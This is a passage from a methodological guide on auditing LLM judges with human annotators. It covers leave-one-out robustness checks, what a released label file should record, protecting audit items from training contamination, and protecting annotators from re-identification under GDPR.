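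The team excluded one annotator, but restoring that person's 14 reviews only moved the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. Leaving out each of the other 46 annotators in turn also made little difference. Alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, and agreement between annotators on which system was better stayed between 70.2% and 73.8%.

This stability is largely due to the size of the study, in which the excluded person had supplied about 1.5% of the reviews. Excluding people for low agreement with others is also risky, because removing dissenters automatically raises agreement, and a dissenter may be the only person applying the rule correctly. Failed attention checks and wrong answers on clear reference items are better grounds for exclusion.

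With few annotators, one person can determine the result. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners scored 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Alpha was 0.76 without examiner A and 0.22 without examiner B. With all three examiners included, alpha rose to 0.73 once three disputed answers to a single question, where the regulations gave no guidance, were dropped. Much of the disagreement came from this gap in the rules, and excluding A as unreliable would have hidden it.

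The chatbot team can run the same check by leaving out each annotator in turn. Without Ines, there is no majority on the ten answers that divide Rosa and Tom. Suppose the judge matches 82 of the 90 answers on which those two agree. Its accuracy is then between 82% and 92%, and the reported 88% depends on how Ines voted on the other ten. If the team has reason to exclude her under a rule it set before labelling began, it should publish the result with and without her labels.

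## What the released label file should contain

Publishing the result with and without Ines gives readers one alternative to the reported 88%. They may also want to leave out Rosa instead of Ines, settle the disagreements by a different rule, or check whether the labels changed over the session. The team can't run every analysis in advance, but it can release a file that lets other people run them.

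### From reanalyses to fields

Readers can recompute agreement if the file gives each annotator's label for each item, as recorded before any vote or discussion. If each annotator keeps the same code throughout, readers can also leave one out and retake the vote. They need the LLM judge's verdict on every item to compare it with the new result, and the item text and guidelines to judge the items and settle disagreements themselves.

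Testing for order effects requires each item's position. Mathur and colleagues could look for these effects in labels from earlier studies because those studies had kept the order, the annotator codes and, for most of the tasks, expert labels. The recorded order should include control items. In the translation data, each batch of 100 items contained 70 ordinary machine translations, ten deliberately damaged translations, ten human translations and ten repeats. If the file included only the ordinary translations, about three in ten of them would appear to follow a different item from the one the worker had just seen.

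Reweighting requires each item's stratum and that stratum's size in the population. Wang and colleagues report both for all five strata, which is enough to convert their raw fault rate of 0.67% into the weighted 0.4%.

If a field is not recorded during the audit, it may be impossible to recover later. *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, a 2026 paper on training small models from larger ones, describes an audit of 20 positive outputs from each of eight systems. The researchers had not stored which outputs came from the same source text, so they could not compare the systems on shared texts, and they treat the audit as purely descriptive.

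### What majority labels leave out

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of release. Most datasets give a single label per item, usually the majority's. Some give the share of annotators who chose each label, which shows where annotators disagreed but not who dissented. Others list every annotator's labels under a code, and a few add facts about the annotators, such as gender or age range.

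One study measured how well majority labels represent individual annotators, using three datasets that had kept the individual labels: hate speech (18 annotators), sentiment (1,481) and emotions (82). Treating six emotions separately gave eight tasks. For each annotator, the study calculated Cohen's kappa between that person's labels and the majority labels. The majority represented most annotators about equally well on joy. On disgust, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators, and agreement was similarly low for about a third of the sentiment annotators.

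The sentiment dataset also recorded annotators' race, gender and political affiliation. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators had 0.37, a significant difference (*p* = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

Some of the low kappas may have other causes. Disgust is probably a rare label, which can lower kappa by itself. Careless annotators also agree less with the majority, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge. The racial gap is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which is about 0.26. The reported test, *F*(2, 2387), also implies 2,390 scores, although the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. This could be a misprint, or some people could have been counted more than once; the analysis script would show which.

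Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and adding sociodemographic information where researchers can do so responsibly. They also ask researchers to document how they recruited and selected annotators and assigned items to them.

The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) considers a single label appropriate when the guidelines prescribe one interpretation, as they do in the chatbot audit. But readers of such an audit still need each annotator's labels to find out whether one annotator applied a different rule. Nine of the hate-speech datasets in the survey lose even more information because they discard the items on which annotators disagreed.

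Some reanalyses need more detail than most public datasets contain. Roitero et al. (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, wanted to replace individual annotators with a language model and see whether the results changed. They needed at least 80 items that two separate groups of people had labelled, with at least two labels from each group. Of the public datasets they had listed, only two qualified, one of film ratings and one of fact-checks.

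### One row for each label

The simplest file has one row for each annotator, item and question, with an extra row if the annotator saw the item twice.

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Item code | A code that stays the same in every file | Link labels to items |
| Question | The question the annotator answered | Compute agreement for each question |
| Stratum | The group from which the team sampled the item | Reweight the result |
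| Annotator | A pseudonym that stays the same throughout | Leave someone out or compare strictness |
| Label | The annotator's own label, before adjudication | Recompute agreement or vote again |
| Position | The item's place in the sequence this person saw, counting seeded items and repeats | Test for order effects |
| Session | The number of the sitting | Separate changes within a sitting from changes between sittings |
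| Phase | Calibration, audit, seeded, repeat or revision | Keep other labels out of the estimate and measure consistency |
| Guideline version | The version in force at the time | Find labels given under an older rule |
| Final label | The label after adjudication | Reproduce the published result |
| Reason for exclusion | Blank if the label counts | Restore excluded labels |

A separate row for each question preserves detail that an overall verdict would lose. Wang and colleagues asked three yes-or-no questions about each benchmark item, one for each passage. For the item about Jamie Elliott, the annotator who objected answered "no" to two questions and "yes" to the third, so a single "fail" would not show which passages were at fault.

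The file should also distinguish questions an annotator skipped from questions the annotator was not shown. In their audit of dialogues with a database assistant, Liu and colleagues showed annotators only the questions relevant to each type of dialogue. If the cells for the other questions are left blank, a reader may think the annotator skipped them. A question that was not shown should have no row, a skipped question should have the entry "no answer", and "cannot judge" should be recorded like any other label.

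The phase column keeps users from mistaking hidden repeats for accidental duplicates. For *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), researchers converted several published datasets into tables with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. They merged duplicate texts and chose randomly between conflicting labels. That is a reasonable way to clean an unfamiliar file, but if the duplicates were hidden repeats, it would discard the evidence of each annotator's consistency.

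### Five rows and a reanalysis

Here are five invented rows from the chatbot audit. A1 is Rosa, A2 is Tom and A3 is Ines. Item P04 is the practice answer about Apollo 11, and Q041 is the answer that gives the Nile's length as 6,600 kilometres. The table omits the columns for the question, the stratum and the reason for exclusion, which are the same in every row; the last is empty.

| Item | Annotator | Label | Position | Session | Phase | Guidelines | Final label |
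|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P04 | A2 | correct | 4 | 0 | calibration | 1 | |
| Q041 | A1 | incorrect | 90 | 2 | audit | 2 | correct |
| Q041 | A2 | correct | 12 | 1 | audit | 2 | correct |
| Q041 | A3 | correct | 47 | 1 | audit | 2 | correct |
| Q041 | A2 | incorrect | 109 | 2 | repeat | 2 | correct |

A reader can use these rows to test how firm the final label for Q041 is. Two of the three annotators, including A2, accepted the answer at first, but A2 rejected it the second time. Replacing A2's first label with the second changes the majority to "incorrect". The judge had marked the answer correct, so the judge's accuracy would fall from 88% to 87%. Making the same swap for all 30 hidden repeats would show how many final labels depend on which of the two showings the team counted.

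Without the phase column, Q041 would appear to have four labels, split two against two. If the file held only final labels, Q041 would look as settled as an item everyone agreed on.

### The files that go with it

| File | Content |
|---|---|
| Guidelines | Every version, with its date and the examples annotators saw |
| Items | Code, exact text, source group and the judge's verdict, plus the size of each stratum in the population |
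| Reference items | Text, reference answer, written reason and any dated corrections |
| Sampling and shuffling code | The population list, the seeds, and the code for the draw and for each annotator's order |
| Analysis script | Code that calculates every published figure from the label file |
| Description | How the team recruited, trained and paid the annotators, and its rules for exclusion |

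The item file should hold the text exactly as annotators saw it, because datasets change. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) replaced 39 questions in one of its two test sets after a human audit. If a team published labels by question number alone after such a change, readers would attach old labels to new questions. A checksum, a hash of the whole file, lets readers confirm that they have the right version.

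The file should include a code for each item's source group when several items have a common origin. For example, the 959 benchmark items of Wang and colleagues fall into 489 clusters, such as questions about the minimum wage in one state. Items in a cluster may share a fault, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent can be too narrow. The code lets readers resample whole clusters instead of single items.

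The sampling code can seed each question separately, as *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* does, by combining the main seed with the question's identifier and using the result to make that question's random choices. Adding or removing one question then leaves the choices for all the others unchanged. With a single stream of random numbers, deleting the tenth question would alter every later choice. The code gives only the planned order, so it does not replace the position column.

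The team should run the analysis script on the files it is about to release. The script may depend on a column that is still in the working copy but that the team removed from the release to protect the annotators.

For the description, Kunilovskaya and colleagues provide a checklist of ten details to report for every annotation task: whether the guidelines are available, how researchers recruited and trained the annotators, the annotators' expertise, education and language proficiency, the numbers of annotators and items, the pay, and any filtering of labels afterwards. For tasks with more than one annotator, the checklist adds agreement and adjudication. In a team of three, some of these details could identify a person and may have to stay general.

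### A release that recorded order

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) compared five screen layouts by having 917 crowdworkers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, with three people labelling each tweet in each layout. The public file has one row for each annotator and tweet, with the annotator's code, the layout, both labels and the tweet's place in a batch of up to 50. Because the file included that place, Beck and colleagues, from the same team, could later study how labels changed over a batch, although their conclusions were limited because annotators saw the tweets in the same order.

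Kern and colleagues drew the tweets from nine strata based on labels from an older study. The file keeps the counts of those labels, so a reader can rebuild the strata and easily reweight the sample.

Other parts are harder to use. According to the codebook, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, the position column is called "tweet_batch" and contains the "tweet ID in batch". Its meaning is clear only from the values, which run from R1 to R50 in the online table. Each row also has only one position, but two of the layouts needed two, because people answered one question for the whole batch and then went through it again for the other. If the second pass kept the same order, the second label for the tenth tweet came on the sixtieth screen. A separate row for each question would have recorded both positions.

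Kern and colleagues report 44,900 pairs of annotator and tweet, but Beck and colleagues later analysed 44,550 pairs from 908 people. The codebook lists no column for exclusions, so readers can't tell from the file alone which pairs the later study left out.

### A release with reconstructed agreement

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on protecting retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents it looks up. Two coders filled in 34 fields for each of 118 papers. The released file has a row for each coder's entry in each field, 8,024 in all (118 × 34 × 2), and a script calculates agreement for every field. The coders agreed on the most important field, the kind of outcome a paper measured, for 106 papers (89.8%, κ = 0.867).

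A reader can rerun the script and get the same figures, but cannot check the 106 agreements. Where the log of disagreements had no entry, the researchers filled in the final label for both coders, so only the 12 logged disagreements preserve the coders' original choices. If the log had missed six others, the true agreement would be 84.7% and kappa about 0.80, but the matrix would be the same. The published figures are therefore best read as upper limits.

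The summary figure also overstates reliability. The median kappa is 0.94 across all 34 fields but 0.87 across the 14 that are strictly categorical. Fifteen fields, which account for 3,540 rows (44% of the matrix), contain free text, such as the reason for a decision, and have a kappa of 1.00. The researchers explain that this text was entered by consensus, so its kappa is not an independent measure of reliability.

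The matrix covers only the papers included in the survey, so a reader also cannot use it to check which papers belonged there. Agreement on inclusion, over 824 papers, was lower (κ = 0.642).

To pass the survey's entry test, each of the 32 annotators had to label at least 95 of 100 items correctly, which someone with 90% accuracy would do only about 6% of the time. All 32 passed, with scores from 95 to 98 and a median of 97. If each annotator were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, we would expect two or three to fail and about six to score 99 or 100. Retakes could explain the narrow range, and so could a few hard items that almost everyone got wrong. Readers could tell which from the answers to each item, but the researchers withheld the test files under their confidentiality agreement with the annotators. They acknowledge that the pass rates are based only on the coordinator's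 report.

Saving each label as the annotator entered it would have avoided the need to reconstruct lost labels. A team that has lost some labels can add a column marking the reconstructed ones, so that readers can exclude them.

### Reference items still in use as tests

Readers need the reference items and their answers to judge whether the annotators learned a sensible standard. But if the team wants to test other annotators with the same items, publishing the answers spoils the test. Even with the answers removed, the label file reveals most of them. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time, their majority label matches the reference answer for about 97% of items.

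The team can withhold the text of items it will reuse and replace each of their labels with "right" or "wrong". Readers can then recompute every annotator's score, though they have to trust the answer key. To show later that it did not change the key, the team can publish a hash of it now and the key itself when it retires the items. The team has to add a long random string to the key before hashing it, because ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations and anyone could otherwise hash them all to find the match.

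A small team will usually do better to publish its practice and seeded items and stop using them. Readers then get the complete set, and two experts can prepare a couple of dozen new items for the next audit.

### Audit items that models may train on

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether four public base models, which have not had the later training to act as assistants, had learned published test items. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 80.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 34.6% of the science questions in GPQA-Main. When leaked items earned no credit, its average score over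 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

These benchmarks are famous and widely copied, so the risk for 100 items in a little-known repository is probably much lower. It also doesn't affect a result from before the release. The damage comes when the team uses the items again. Suppose a new version of the chatbot judge is right 88% of the time on unfamiliar answers but has memorised the final labels of 35 audit items. Its expected match rate is

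$$0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.88 \approx 0.92.$$

If it has memorised 80 of them, the rate is about 98%.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists several precautions: keeping a private set, encrypting the test data, publishing items without their solutions, and adding a *canary*, a unique string that shows up in a model's output if the model has trained on the file. Encryption can be as simple as a password-protected archive with the password printed next to it, which stops most automatic collection but not a human reader. A canary does not prevent contamination by itself, and it is lost if someone copies only the items. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), several of the best-known benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, have no canary.

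*AgentFairBench* (2026) uses the same canary string in its public repository and on every item of a private set. If a model reproduces the string, working out which of the two leaked requires knowing whether the model's developers had access to the repository. Separate strings for the public and private items would show which leaked without that knowledge.

*Excess Separability* also recommends setting aside a random part of the items from the start and releasing it separately, or only to people who agree not to pass it on. In the chatbot audit, the team could label the next 100 unused answers in the hash ranking and keep them private. A judge that has seen neither set should do about equally well on both. With sets this small, the comparison would detect a rise from 88% to 98% about three times in four, but a rise to 92% only about one time in six.

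A team that plans to reuse its audit set can publish the codes, the annotators' labels and the judge's verdicts now, and share the text only on request. Readers can recompute agreement, leave out an annotator, test for order effects and reweight strata without the text. They need the answers only if they want to settle the disagreements themselves.

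## How annotators can be identified from released labels, and how to prevent it

Withholding the item text keeps a test usable, but it doesn't protect the annotators. Anyone who works out that A1 is Rosa can see how many seeded items she got wrong, how often she contradicted herself on the hidden repeats and how much stricter she was than Tom. An employer could hold that against her. If the items were political posts instead of factual answers, her labels would also reveal her opinions.

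### Routes to identification

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, researchers know each worker only by a 14-character code. *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (Lease, Hullman and colleagues, 2013) warned that this code could expose the worker's identity. Amazon used the same code for everything else the person did on its site. A web search for the code often turned up product reviews and wish lists, and in many cases a name and photograph (UT Austin News, *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All*, 2013). Lease (2013) advised researchers in a mailing-list announcement of the finding not to post the codes online, and added that workers had explicitly asked them not to.

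The finding is old, and searching for a worker's platform code may no longer work. In the undated blog post *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*, psadil reports searching for their own code and finding nothing, though they had only recently joined the platform. A team that leaves platform codes out of the released file doesn't need to know whether the search still works.

Hashing worker codes is not enough, because anyone can hash a list of candidate codes and look for a match. Mechanical Turk had about 500,000 workers in 2013, and a laptop can hash that many codes in about a second. Without a list, an attacker would have to search roughly 6 × 10²¹ possible strings of 14 letters and digits, which is far too many to try, but earlier datasets that included worker codes supply part of a list. If a team hashes its members' email addresses instead, an attacker might only need to try the addresses of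 the 40 people in the department.

The shuffling code can also leak names. If the team calculated each annotator's item order from a published seed and the annotator's email address, a reader can calculate the order for every candidate and see whose matches the recorded positions. The team should use a random code instead of the email address.

In a small team, readers may not need any code to identify annotators, because they can find the candidates in the author list or the acknowledgements. Kunilovskaya and colleagues describe their 12 annotators as two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six PhD students and two master's students, including some of the paper's 13 authors. If a label file gave each annotator's rank, readers could narrow a professor's labels to two people. If the chatbot audit's acknowledgements thank Rosa, Tom and Ines in that order, a reader can guess which of them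 is A1.

Several other fields can give an annotator away:

- **Clock times.** Colleagues know who works late on Sundays and who was on holiday in the second week of August. A time-zone offset can reveal a country.
- **Comments.** If Ines writes "the actual president" when she means the current one, a reader may guess that her first language is Spanish or Portuguese. Annotators also mention their jobs and their own research.
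- **Demographics.** Facts that are common separately can be rare together. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, illustrates this with a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The example comes from the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026).
- **File metadata.** A spreadsheet may store the name of the person who last saved it. A script may contain a folder path with a username, and a public code repository may keep an earlier version of the file in its history.

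A pseudonym can also become an identifier if the team reuses it. Suppose one release describes annotator A2 as a nurse in her fifties, and a second release uses the same code and includes clock times. A reader can join the two files and learn more about her than either shows alone. The EDPB describes advertisers using pseudonyms in this way to follow visitors from site to site without learning their names. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a service that replaces Amazon's worker IDs with its own codes. This breaks the link to Amazon, but if a worker keeps the same code in every study, readers can still join published files that contain it.

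### Why k-anonymity fails with three to six annotators

A standard safeguard for tables about people is *k-anonymity*. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least *k* people. With *k* = 5, for example, at least five people must share each combination of age band, gender and occupation. Data owners usually achieve this by making values coarser, such as replacing "34" with "30–39", or by deleting the records of people whose combination is still too rare.

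With three annotators, any *k* above 1 requires all three to have the same quasi-identifiers, because anyone who differed would be in a group of one. Six annotators can form three pairs or two groups of three, but *k* = 4 requires all six to match. The quasi-identifier columns then don't distinguish anyone, so the team might as well delete them.

Deleting other identifying details does not make the annotators anonymous, because the labels themselves can act as quasi-identifiers. In the released file, A1 rejected the Nile answer on first sight and the other two accepted it. If Rosa complained about that answer over lunch, anyone at the table can tell that she is A1 and look up her other 99 labels. A team of three would have to remove every disagreement to make the labels k-anonymous, but readers need individual labels to study those disagreements.

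The team could delete the annotator column and publish only how many people chose each label for each item. Readers could not then link Rosa's labels across items. But if all three annotators chose "incorrect" for an item, anyone who knows who the annotators were also knows what each of them chose.

### What random noise costs

Instead of hiding who gave a label, the team can make the labels themselves uncertain by flipping some of them at random before release. The usual measure of protection comes from *differential privacy*. Its parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much a published label can reveal: any published value is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one true label as under the other. For a label with two possible values, the team achieves this by flipping it with probability

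$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

With ε = 1 per label, $f = 1/(1 + 2.718) \approx 0.27$, so about 27 of each annotator's 100 labels would be wrong. The table gives the expected effect on the chatbot audit.

| | Before noise | After noise |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which Rosa and Tom agree | 90% | 59% |
| Cohen's kappa for Rosa and Tom | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Wrong majority labels on items that all three got right | 0% | 18% |

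Readers who know the flip rate can correct for it on average, but not precisely. The noise alone gives Rosa's corrected share of "incorrect" labels a standard error of 9.6 percentage points, and her real share is only four points above Tom's. With 10,000 labels the standard error would be about one point, so the method suits large surveys much better.

The noise does not even hide Rosa reliably. The limit of ε = 1 applies to each label separately, so a hundred labels together reveal more than one does. Someone who knew the original labels for the ten items where Rosa and Tom disagreed could tell which noisy record was whose about 98% of the time. Weaker noise would damage the data less, but with ε = 3 about 95% of the published labels would match the originals, leaving little doubt about what each annotator chose.

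### Measures that work, in order

The team should start by collecting less data about annotators, because data it never collects can't leak and the team won't have to decide later whether to publish them. An audit of factual answers doesn't need the annotators' ages, for example. Many annotation tools also record IP addresses and browser details unless someone switches this off.

Next, the team gives each annotator a pseudonym for this release only. It assigns them at random, since readers can guess who is who if the pseudonyms follow alphabetical order or the order of joining. If the team assigns the pseudonyms before drawing the item orders, it can also use them in the shuffling calculation.

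The *key* is the list that matches codes to names. The team needs the key until it has paid everyone, corrected any errors and passed the deadline for annotators to withdraw. It should then destroy every copy, including those in email, backups and the annotation tool's database. If Ines is due to rescore some items next year, the team can keep the key until then, encrypted and stored away from the labels.

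Position and session number can replace clock times in almost every analysis of order effects. If breaks matter, the team can add a rough interval since the previous session, such as "same day" or "more than a week", without giving dates.

A person needs to read the comments, because their style or subject can identify the writer even after names are removed. The team can publish a category for each reason, such as "false side remark" or "rounding", and withhold the original text. A second person should check the categories, because readers will not have the text to check them against.

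The team reports demographics only as totals for the whole group. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed ways of protecting document-retrieval systems, describe their 32 annotators collectively as having backgrounds in fields such as machine learning, security and information science. In a team of three, even a total can reveal too much, since "all three annotators are over 50" gives the age band of each.

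If other researchers need data that is not safe to publish, the team can give them restricted access. It can share the data with named researchers who agree not to identify anyone, or run their scripts on the full file and send back only the results. Running the scripts gives the team more control, but the team still has to check that no result singles out an annotator.

| Field | Risk | Treatment | Analysis lost |
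|---|---|---|---|
| Platform code or email address | Leads to a profile or another dataset | Random code for this release | Following a person across releases |
| Clock times | Reveal working hours, holidays or time zone | Position, session and rough interval | Effects of the hour or weekday |
| Seconds per item | A colleague may recognise an unusual pace | Average for each session | Finding individual rushed labels |
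| Written reasons | Reveal language, job or style | Categories; text withheld | Checking the original reasoning |
| Demographics | Few people share a combination | Totals for the whole team | Comparing groups |
| Practice labels | Colleagues heard them in the meeting | Separate codes, or totals | Linking practice scores to audit scores |
| File properties and history | Contain names | Plain-text file in a new repository | None |
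| Audit labels | A colleague may remember one | Publish with informed consent, or restrict access | None if published; public reanalysis if restricted |

The row on practice labels matters because these labels can reveal who an annotator is. In the calibration meeting, everyone heard that only Rosa had marked the Apollo answer "incorrect". If the released file uses the same annotator codes for practice and audit labels, anyone from that meeting can quickly find Rosa's code and identify her audit labels. Using separate codes for the practice labels prevents this.

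### The case for and against releasing demographics

Readers can study differences between groups only if they know which group each annotator belongs to. Prabhakaran and colleagues could compare White and Black annotators because the sentiment dataset recorded each person's race. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite other studies in which demographics affected judgments of offensiveness, and social and political attitudes affected labels for sexism and misogyny. When they score papers, they expect demographic details only for tasks about subjective language and social meaning.

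The risk is greatest for people from small groups, who are also the most easily outvoted. In the sentiment dataset, only four annotators were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, two were Middle Eastern and one was non-binary. An acquaintance who knew that the non-binary annotator had taken part could find their labels from the gender column alone.

For a team of three, there is little reason to publish the annotators' demographics, because doing so would expose them and the data would have almost no analytical value. Suppose Rosa and Ines are women and Tom is a man. If Tom's labels differ from the women's, no statistical test can show whether the cause is gender or something else about Tom.

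In larger projects, the team can publish each annotator's demographic group if the group is big enough, and merge the smaller groups. Merging them would not have affected the comparison by Prabhakaran and colleagues, who left out groups of fewer than 50 people because those groups had too little data. The team also needs to check combinations, since a large age band and a large occupation may have only one annotator in common.

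Merging small demographic groups can prevent researchers from studying them later, when several pooled datasets might include enough people from one group. Keeping a restricted copy with the original groups still allows such studies. Researchers can then pool demographics even from many three-person audits, each of which is useless for this purpose by itself.

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in EU law

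The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, which do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* gives the legal definition of pseudonymised data as data that nobody can attribute to a specific person without additional information, which the holder keeps separate and protected. In the chatbot audit, the key is this additional information.

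The EDPB adopted guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines* (2025), they treat data as personal if someone could use additional information to link the data to an individual. On that reading, a file of coded labels would remain personal data as long as a key to the codes exists.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice put more weight on who holds data when deciding whether it is personal. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that they had not been told their comments would go to Deloitte.

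The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises three findings. A personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it, so the comments related to the people who wrote them. Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may be unable to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people applies when the data are collected, and depends on whether the collector can identify them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) could identify the people who commented, so it had to tell them about the recipient, Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

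The ruling concerned written comments, but its first finding probably also covers labels such as "condescending", which express an opinion. A label such as "incorrect" less clearly expresses an opinion when the annotator is applying a fixed rule. Even so, a label file describes what each annotator did, and the EDPB counts information about a person's actions as relating to that person.

The EDPB was still working on its pseudonymisation guidelines after the ruling, according to its *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026). In July 2026 it also adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for comment until 30 October, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports. Under the draft, the same file can be anonymous for one party and personal data for another. The draft allows some risk of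 identification, as long as it is insignificant in practice.

The draft proposes three tests, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous, and data that fail any of them need closer analysis. A record is everything in the file known to relate to the same person, so A1's 100 labels form one record. Keeping them together under one code makes the first test hard to pass, and if the data failed it, the team would have to consider whether anyone could use that record to single out Rosa.

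Who might identify Rosa depends on how the team releases the file. A file sent only to a distant institute that knows nobody on the team and keeps it secure may be anonymous for that institute. A public download also reaches Rosa's colleagues, and the EDPB draft lists colleagues among the people who may hold identifying information. The draft cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, and accepts a contractual ban on identification only as a complement to technical measures. It treats a whole dataset as containing personal data if even one person in it is identifiable, unless the holder handles the parts separately.

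Destroying the key that links annotators to their labels helps, but it may not make the labels anonymous, because the team will remember who gave some of them. A team of three to six colleagues in the EU should assume that its public label file contains personal data and follow the GDPR when releasing it.

The EU's legal definition of personal data had not changed by late 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. The EU's privacy authorities objected (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In October 2026, the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. An earlier draft of their position would have stated that pseudonymised data are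 not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*).

When White wrote, the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and the institutions would then have to negotiate the final text. Even if the September wording became law, it would make little difference to a small team's public file, because colleagues who download the file may well be able to identify the annotators.

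### What colleagues can recognise and what consent should say

Rosa, Tom and Ines can identify one another's records however the file is treated, because they remember what they said to one another. Each can find their own record by remembering a few of their labels, then tell the other two apart by remembering one item on which those two disagreed. Supervisors who attended the calibration meeting may also be able to identify the annotators. The team should not promise anonymity, and should explain this before anyone starts labelling.

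Consent wording for the chatbot audit might read:

> We will publish each of your labels with its position and session number, under a random code instead of your name. People who know the team may be able to work out which code is yours. They could then see your mistakes and how often you changed your mind. We will not publish your comments or working hours. Until 1 March, you can ask us to leave out your labels. After publication, we cannot recall copies that other people have made.

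If the team plans to share comments or demographics with other researchers, it must tell annotators and describe who will receive them. After *EDPS v SRB*, a team in the EU cannot skip this on the grounds that the recipients will see only codes. Annotators should be able to refuse this extra sharing and still take part.

Some annotators want credit for their work, but naming them in the acknowledgements reveals whose labels are in the file. The team therefore needs to ask about acknowledgements separately. It can let each annotator choose, after pointing out that if two of the three are named, colleagues will probably guess the third.

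A junior researcher may find it hard to refuse a supervisor, so someone who does not manage the annotators should collect the consent forms and tell the team only which fields it may publish. Each annotator should also see their own rows as they will appear before release, because it is hard to understand what "we will publish your labels" means without seeing a list of your own errors.

If Ines declines to have her individual labels published, the team can release the number of "incorrect" labels for each item and the range of results from leaving out each annotator in turn. Readers then cannot test for order effects or compare the annotators' strictness. Ines would still have to agree to the release of the counts, because every unanimous item reveals her label to anyone who knows she took part.
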